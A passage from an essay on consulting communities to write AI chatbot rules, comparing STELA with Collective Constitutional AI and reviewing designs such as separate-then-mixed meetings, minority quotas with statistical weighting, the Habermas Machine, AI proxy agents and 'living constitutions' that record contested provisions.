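STELA and Collective Constitutional AI resemble two of the designs in the invented case. STELA combined the lists from separate communities, while Collective Constitutional AI used group-aware consensus to score votes from a broad sample. If grouping determined most of a ruleset's content, the two documents should emphasise very different things.

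STELA put more weight on impartiality and factual accuracy than any of the three developers' lists its researchers examined, and the public constitution likewise puts more weight on them than Anthropic's own list. By a rough count, eight of the public constitution's 75 principles concern truth or accuracy and about five concern balance or impartiality. None of the 58 principles that Anthropic's employees put together calls for balance, and inaccuracy appears there mainly as one item in a list of faults to avoid.

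Consulting lay people at all therefore seems to have mattered more on these subjects than how the researchers grouped them. This inference is tentative because the developers' lists were written for a different purpose. Anthropic used human ratings to make its models helpful and relied on the constitution mainly to make them harmless, which may be why its list includes little about giving accurate answers.

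The documents differ more in how specific their rules are. One STELA rule is that the chatbot should give several points of view on political questions, but make clear when the facts strongly favour one of them. The nearest public principle calls for balanced information that "reflects all sides of a situation", but does not cover cases where the evidence is lopsided. When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution whether climate change is real, it first said that it did not make such judgements, then that there is an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is. STELA's rule would require the model to make that consensus clear.

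Bergman and colleagues argue that consulting marginalised communities can yield specific principles that other methods do not. They point to earlier research in which vague rules led human raters to interpret the same rule differently. That is a good reason to want specific rules, but the comparison cannot show that separate groups produced them, because almost everything else about the two projects differed too:

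| | STELA | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 people from four communities | 1,002 US adults |
| Material | Chatbot replies about their own community | General statements, 21 of them supplied by the researchers |
| Activity | 90 minutes of discussion | Voting without discussion |
| What got a rule in | One objection | High agreement in both opinion groups |
| Who wrote the rules | Researchers, from notes and transcripts | Participants, whose wording researchers merged and edited |

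The voting alone could explain much of the difference in specificity. Each detail gives somebody a reason to disagree. Suppose a rule has three details, 90% of people accept each one, and objections to one detail are unrelated to objections to the others. Only 73% of people will accept the whole rule, and the rule will score 0.53 with two opinion groups. A vague rule that 95% of people like will score 0.90. Requiring high agreement therefore favours vague rules, whoever is voting. In STELA, a detailed objection from one person was enough.

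The material given to participants also affected the rules. STELA's dialogues gave nobody a reason to mention AI systems seeking power, but participants in Collective Constitutional AI could write statements on whatever they chose. They wrote four against AI controlling, ruling or eradicating people, the researchers wrote a similar one, and the final document includes principles on this. Ordinary people evidently care about the subject and raise it when the question allows them to.

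Some of the public constitution's content came from Anthropic. Six of the seven opening statements that drew on the company's own principles have a close counterpart in the final document. Huang and colleagues think the opening statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But those statements were also candidates for inclusion, and the ones that passed must account for part of the overlap between the two constitutions.

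The seventh statement, that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, is the closest match to rule B in the real data. It did not make it into the public constitution. In STELA, by contrast, Southeast Asian participants asked for a rule against denigrating a group's culture or customs, and participants in three of the four communities objected to a chatbot that treated one culture as the norm. The public constitution does have a general principle about accepting people of different races, ages and religions. The general idea seems to have passed the vote while a more specific version did not, as one would expect if the majority were lukewarm. But the wordings differ, and people may have disliked the phrase "non-Western" more than the idea.

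Researchers could settle some of these questions cheaply by asking a representative sample to vote on STELA's 38 rules. If most of the rules passed, that would mean mixed groups accept them but had not thought of them, and organisers would need better ways of collecting ideas. If the rules specific to one community failed, the vote itself would be the obstacle, and showing people more examples would not be enough.

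### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Even a large difference between two rulesets matters only if it changes what a model does. Nobody seems to have trained one model on rules from separate groups and another on rules from a mixed group. The closest experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied whose ratings a model learned from. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on subjects related to gender. All the replies came from the same pool, whereas in STELA the material depended on who was rating.

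The groups judged the replies differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. But members of the same group often disagreed too, so they were not fully like-minded. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

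The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using seven base models, and had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. The differences were small but consistent:

| Ratings used in training | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's compared with men's | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Liberals' compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
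| White participants' compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |

In each row, the group that judged the replies more harshly produced the model with the better score. For instance, women saw more toxicity in the replies, and the model that learned from them was less toxic. This doesn't mean that one group's feedback is better, because another AI model did the scoring, and it may judge emotional awareness more like some groups than others. That is possible even though Ali and colleagues found that the scoring model agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

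How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. Compared with a model that had no such training, toxicity fell by these amounts:

| How conflicting ratings were combined | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

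Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. A shortage of training data is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Raters disagreed about some 85% of the 1,761 replies, so keeping only the unanimous ones left roughly 260, and a model trained on so few would probably improve less whatever the raters thought.

The gap between averaging and majority voting is more interesting because both methods can give each reply a single rating. One rater's strong objection changes the average but may not change the majority rating. But with about three raters per reply and five possible ratings, many replies would have had no majority, so the outcome also depends on how the researchers handled ties. The test supports keeping disagreement in the training data, but it provides less evidence about who benefits, because it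 measured toxicity rather than whether people in the minority found that the model reflected their views.

These participants rated replies individually and wrote no rules, so the experiment concerns whom a developer asks, not the effect of discussion among participants. Other models resemble a consultation even less. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examines OpinionGPT, which has eleven add-ons, each trained on text from a single demographic group. Each add-on learns to sound like its group, but the group's rules for a chatbot could call for quite different behavior, since people who argue fiercely online may still want a chatbot to be calm and impartial.

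Training a model for a particular population can also fail to make its answers more like that population's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models' answers with survey respondents' answers, both before and after the models received training meant to adapt them to German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons with demographic subgroups, the German training improved the match in 42.5% and worsened it in 49.7%. The Mexican training had similar results. Even for subgroups within Germany, the German training improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and the average match became slightly worse. A developer that trains a model on a community's rules should show the finished model's answers to members of that community, because even a good consultation and a faithful ruleset don't guarantee that the model will behave as they wanted.

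## Designs that use both kinds of group

In the invented case, Rule B, under which a chatbot asks about users' customs, was included in the ruleset only when the minority voted separately. Organisers could instead let the minority prepare its proposals separately and then discuss them with the majority. Other designs add minority members to the mixed tables, use AI to relay views between people, or write the remaining disagreement into the rules.

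### Separate meetings followed by a mixed one

Abdullah and colleagues suggest that members of a separate meeting should check whether the organisers' questions fit their experience, work out how each proposal would affect them, and add their own proposals. In a consultation on chatbot rules, they could hand over draft rules, the conversations that prompted them, and any objections from within the group. Every mixed table would then have Rule B and the arguments for it, including the one-third of tables with no one from the minority.

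Australia used this sequence in 2001 for a deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. Indigenous people met first in several regions, and their discussions informed the proposals that a national sample later considered in Canberra. *Using Enclave Groups to Discuss Workplace Cultural Diversity and Community Inclusion* describes 14 focus groups in a rural town in the American Midwest, five of them for culturally diverse employees. The researchers used what they heard to frame the issue before holding public meetings.

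Everyday Democracy, an American organisation, designed a longer sequence for its dialogues on racism. Participants could meet twice with people of their own race or ethnicity, then six times in mixed groups, then once more in the separate groups. Multiracial participants could join any group where they felt they belonged, or a group of their own, so the organisers did not have to assign them an identity. Abdullah and colleagues present the series as an example and do not claim that it worked.

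The closing session seems especially useful for writing rules, because revisions can remove a proposal's main point. The majority might accept Rule B only after someone shortens it to "respect all cultures", which would not require the chatbot to ask anything. Members could notice this in a final separate meeting. A note-taker can also misrepresent a community earlier by reporting what most members thought as the view of everyone in it.

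Some people need to attend both stages so that someone at the mixed tables can explain a proposal and agree to amend it. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the participatory budget has neighbourhood meetings send representatives to district and city meetings, which discuss the neighbourhood's priorities further and may reject them. Researchers credit Brazil's participatory budgets with moving public investment towards neglected neighbourhoods, although Abdullah and colleagues note that the effect of such forums is hard to separate from the rest of politics.

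A like-minded group may also become more extreme before the mixed meeting. Abdullah and colleagues expect less of this on new issues, because people have not yet formed strong opinions about them. Sunstein's research suggests otherwise, since groups polarize readily when their members share a weak leaning. Both could be right, because the members of a group may share a weak leaning on a new issue or none at all. In one forum on nanotechnology, separate groups of enthusiasts and sceptics reached similar recommendations, which is mildly reassuring.

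Few studies have directly tested the sequence. *Social identity and negotiation*, by Eggins, Haslam and Reynolds, reports two experiments, with 104 and 195 participants, in which some people met members of their own group before a joint negotiation. These people identified more strongly with their own group, as a critic would fear, but were also more satisfied with the negotiation. In the second experiment, they were probably more satisfied because they had come to see both sides as part of one larger group. However, people can be satisfied with a negotiation that gave them very little.

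In a bachelor's thesis, *The Role of Group Composition in Shaping Perceived Influence in Citizen Assemblies*, Rielmann (2025) varied the order of the two kinds of group. Thirty-six students discussed university budget cuts twice, once in a same-gender group and once in a mixed one. The order made no significant difference to how influential they felt, but Rielmann calculated that the test needed 52 people, so it could easily have missed an effect. Women felt most influential in same-gender groups that met after a mixed discussion, which is a faint hint in favour of a closing session.

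Organisational psychologists have a similar sequence called the ASPIRe model. It is meant to work with people's existing identities instead of against them, and it begins by finding out which identities they value (Peters, 2012). A consultation could likewise ask people which groups matter to them before forming any. Nobody seems to have tested whether meeting separately first changes the rules that a mixed group later writes.

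### Extra seats for a minority

A separate stage doesn't help a minority member who then sits alone at a mixed table. She may feel constantly watched, or feel that everyone expects her to speak for her whole group. Organisers can prevent this by inviting more members of the minority than its share of the population would require. The Australian poll also did this. According to Participedia, a website that documents public participation, its organisers chose 400 people at random but deliberately over-represented Indigenous Australians. The organisers of a later Australian forum, the Citizens' Parliament, made a smaller adjustment. In a text on the Parliament of Australia website, the political scientist John Dryzek explains that they altered the random selection of 150 people to make sure it included several Indigenous participants.

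The cost to representativeness depends on what the organisers count. Suppose that a minority is 10% of the population and that a panel of 100 includes 30 of its members, three at each of ten tables. If opinions are the same as in the invented case, a simple count would put support for Rule A at 78.5% instead of 89.5%. Organisers can correct this by giving each person in group $g$ a weight of

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the panel}}$$

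Each minority member then counts as a third of a vote (0.10/0.30) and each majority member as 1.29 votes (0.90/0.70), which brings support for Rule A back to 89.5%. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation for the effective size of the sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{119} \approx 84$$

The panel of 100 therefore measures the whole population's opinion about as precisely as a panel of 84 without the extra seats. In return, having 30 minority members instead of ten cuts the margin of error on the minority's own opinion from about 31 percentage points to 18.

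Weights can correct a count of private answers, but not the effect of a table's makeup on its discussion. Having three minority members at every table changes what the other seven hear, and so may change what they think. A critic could say that such a panel shows how a different public would reason. This objection has some force for a deliberative poll, which is supposed to represent the actual public, but a random table where nobody has encountered the problem that Rule B addresses is not a very good model of an informed public either. The objection is stronger if each table has to issue a joint recommendation, because weights can't correct that afterwards.

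The method can also cover only a few minorities at each table. Three members of each of four minorities would need 12 places at a table of ten, unless some people belonged to more than one, so organisers would have to decide which minorities matter most for the question. Sitting with others from the same minority also does not guarantee influence, as the experiment on sharing earnings showed for women under majority rule.

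Khoban (2022), in *Social Difference and the Common Good*, also raises the concern that participants usually know how the organisers selected them. Quotas can therefore draw attention to group differences as well as secure a group's presence. Organisers could reduce this effect by describing the sample as a whole and not telling individuals which quota they fill.

### The Habermas Machine

AI mediation can mix people's opinions without seating them together. In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for a group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

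1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The machine drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick the leading drafts.
3. The members rank these drafts and so choose a winner.
4. The members write critiques of the winner. The machine uses them to draft new statements, the members rank these, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

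One question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs by majority, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes adding a veto for minorities.

Participants nevertheless endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and revised statements won more approval than first versions. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its share of weight, probably because the people who dislike a first statement have the most to say in their critiques. But the minorities in the DeepMind experiments were minorities of opinion, so the result doesn't show how the machine would treat someone whose background differs from everyone else's.

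Tessler and colleagues point to ways the system could treat some participants unfairly. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would misrepresent their votes. The drafting stage did not guarantee varied drafts, so the option a minority wanted might never have been included. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

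The participants also never spoke to one another, which protected them from social pressure but gave them little chance to build trust. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that people may rank a statement highly because they like its wording, without having reasoned their way towards one another's views. The fall in division suggests that some people did change their minds, though it doesn't show why. Acceptable wording has some value in itself for a rule that governs a chatbot. But the most acceptable wording may be vague, as it often was in the public constitution, and Tessler and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the size of the group.

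They suggest handling large groups in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would merge the statements of ten tables at a time, then merge the ten results. Nobody has shown that this works, and the seating would matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people belong to a minority, and that a table's statement reflects the minority's view only if most people at the table share it. With random seating, the chance that even one table has six or more minority members is about 1.5%. If the organisers seat the minority together and merge its ten tables first, its view reaches the last round as one of ten statements. The real machine does not simply follow each table's majority, so random seating would probably hurt the minority less than this example suggests. A staged process could still benefit from some separate tables for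 minorities.

### AI agents that speak for people

With the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions and critiques. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a design in which an AI agent takes a person's place. The agent interviews the person and then argues for that person's views in a text discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round under an alias, while a separate agent drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. Equal turns and aliases should remove some of the advantages that high-status people have in face-to-face discussions. An agent could also represent a community, so a group that met separately could send its agent to many mixed discussions.

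The researchers first tried this with simulated people and open-ended policies, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. They then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, where one priority can gain only if another loses. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

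Here $p_i$ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the percentage in the group's budget. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group gives each priority 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, people gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state the figures they wanted. Exaggerating those figures helped less than stating them plainly. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Discussions through agents could therefore still be unequal, favouring people who know how to instruct an agent or have access to a better model. Organisers could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but it would be harder to stop people from telling their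 agents not to compromise.

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 Americans to try three methods and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. On average, participants gave 7.6 to taking part themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, which matches the results of a longer questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 rating, agents closed just over half of the gap.

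The direct discussion was also unusual, because each participant talked with four AI agents and no other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, which the study did not include. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". The study did not measure whether people with unusual views did worse, so it provides little evidence on whether agents would help a minority.

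There is also a question about whether agents can deliberate at all. Flechtner compared groups of five language models with human citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics, using a measure called the deliberative reason index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after the discussion. The index is

$$\text{DRI} = 1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

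where $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is the same person's ranking of the policies, $\rho$ measures how similar two people's answers are, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Two people who see the considerations alike but rank the policies differently lower the score. A group can disagree and still score well if its members' different preferences match their different views of the considerations.

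| | Human assemblies | Language models | Language models with assigned personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between members' answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
| Change in the index after discussion | +0.099 | +0.029 | −0.058 |

The models were as polite and as ready to give reasons as people were, but their answers were about a third as varied at the start. People's answers moved closer together during discussion, while the models' answers moved very slightly apart. Some uniformity is unsurprising, since in most groups all five agents ran on the same model with the same instructions. But mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance between answers only to about 9.5.

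Flechtner also gave the models personas that reflected the opinions of real assembly members. The models then varied more than people do, but the index did not change significantly. They came to agree more about the considerations, while their policy preferences hardly moved. In human assemblies on the same topics, preferences had converged more than considerations. This was a small pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, and the extra variety suggests that the personas may have been caricatures. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

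Agents that have interviewed real people at least start from real differences between them. But members of a minority cannot assume that their agent will defend a position as they would, or that they would accept a compromise the agents reach. Anthis and colleagues favour using AI to support human participation, not to replace it, as does Flechtner. A consultation on chatbot rules could use agents between the separate and mixed meetings to explore possible compromises, and people could then discuss the results themselves.

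### Recording disagreement in the document

Some disagreements will remain after any of these designs. *Living constitutions* would record them by labelling a provision "contested" and putting a minority text beside the main one, with a note of who proposed each and why. It would label a provision "settled" if the drafting committee agreed on it without serious objection, as would probably happen with a rule against mocking a user's customs. An "underdetermined" provision would deliberately leave the answer open until the model is in use, for example because the law differs between countries.

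The committee reviews contested provisions at regular intervals. It can mark a provision as settled once the disagreement has faded, or adopt the minority text as the main one. Because the record includes minority texts, it would also show whether the same community loses every time.

*Living constitutions* suggests that, besides following one text by default, a model could respond to a contested rule by presenting the range of positions or passing the decision to a human. Explaining two views of wedding customs to everyone who asks for help with a guest list would soon become tiresome, so a default with an alternative seems more practical in that case. Too many contested provisions could make the whole document unclear. The paper says technical methods should be able to handle this, but it does not report training a model on such a document.

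People could also abuse the procedure. In the paper's simulation, some citizens flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. Averaged over all levels of abuse, the committee then recognised only 46% of genuine disagreements, compared with 83% when the abusers proposed harmful rules instead. False claims could therefore keep a minority with a real complaint out of the document. Giving developers three-quarters of the committee's seats kept harmful rules out almost entirely, but only because the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. That arrangement would also leave citizens with little power over the document.

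### One specification or several

A developer could instead write separate defaults for separate communities. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* argues that any specification reflects a particular group's preferences, and that calling one universal mainly hides whose preferences they are. It criticises both STELA and Collective Constitutional AI for merging people's preferences into one set of general principles. For example, STELA has a rule that a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. This makes sense for a chatbot that advises voters, but a video game character playing the user's old friend would have to break it.

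That example shows that rules need to fit the situation, but a single document can contain rules for different situations. OpenAI's Model Spec already has defaults that users can change, and an exception for fiction would let the game character keep its role. The case for several specifications is stronger when communities disagree about the same situation. If members of the majority and the minority both ask for help with a wedding, an exception for fiction won't help determine whose customs the chatbot should assume. A shared default will usually follow the larger group's customs, and the smaller group will have to keep correcting the chatbot.

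One argument for a single specification is that it makes developers easier to hold accountable. A journalist or regulator can test a model against one document, but 50 would be much harder to check, and a developer could bury an unpopular rule in one of them. Another argument is that some rules protect people outside the conversation. A chatbot should refuse to help any user harass a neighbour, whatever the user's community prefers. Supporters of several specifications can accept both arguments by keeping a common set of firm rules and letting communities vary only the defaults.

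A harder question is who decides which defaults a person gets. A developer that assigns them by location or language will give minorities the majority's rules. If community leaders decide, they may impose rules on members who disagree, such as a teenager who wants advice their elders would not give. Letting each user choose avoids both problems, but it doesn't help when people from different communities use the same chatbot together, for instance to plan a wedding between their families. They would still need a shared default or a rule that the chatbot should ask them.

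A single document with contested provisions and a set of documents with common firm rules could produce nearly the same chatbot. They would differ mainly in who controls the text. *Living constitutions* gives control to a committee. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* proposes giving communities more control than that, because so far they have mostly supplied opinions for a developer to use or ignore. This would suit a community with the time and skill to maintain its own rules, but one without them might do better with a well-drafted minority text in a document that someone else maintains.

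Whichever rule is the default has an advantage, since many people never change their settings. The company could remove that advantage by asking every new user which customs to follow. But that is close to Rule B, so the majority would first have to accept much of what the minority had asked for.
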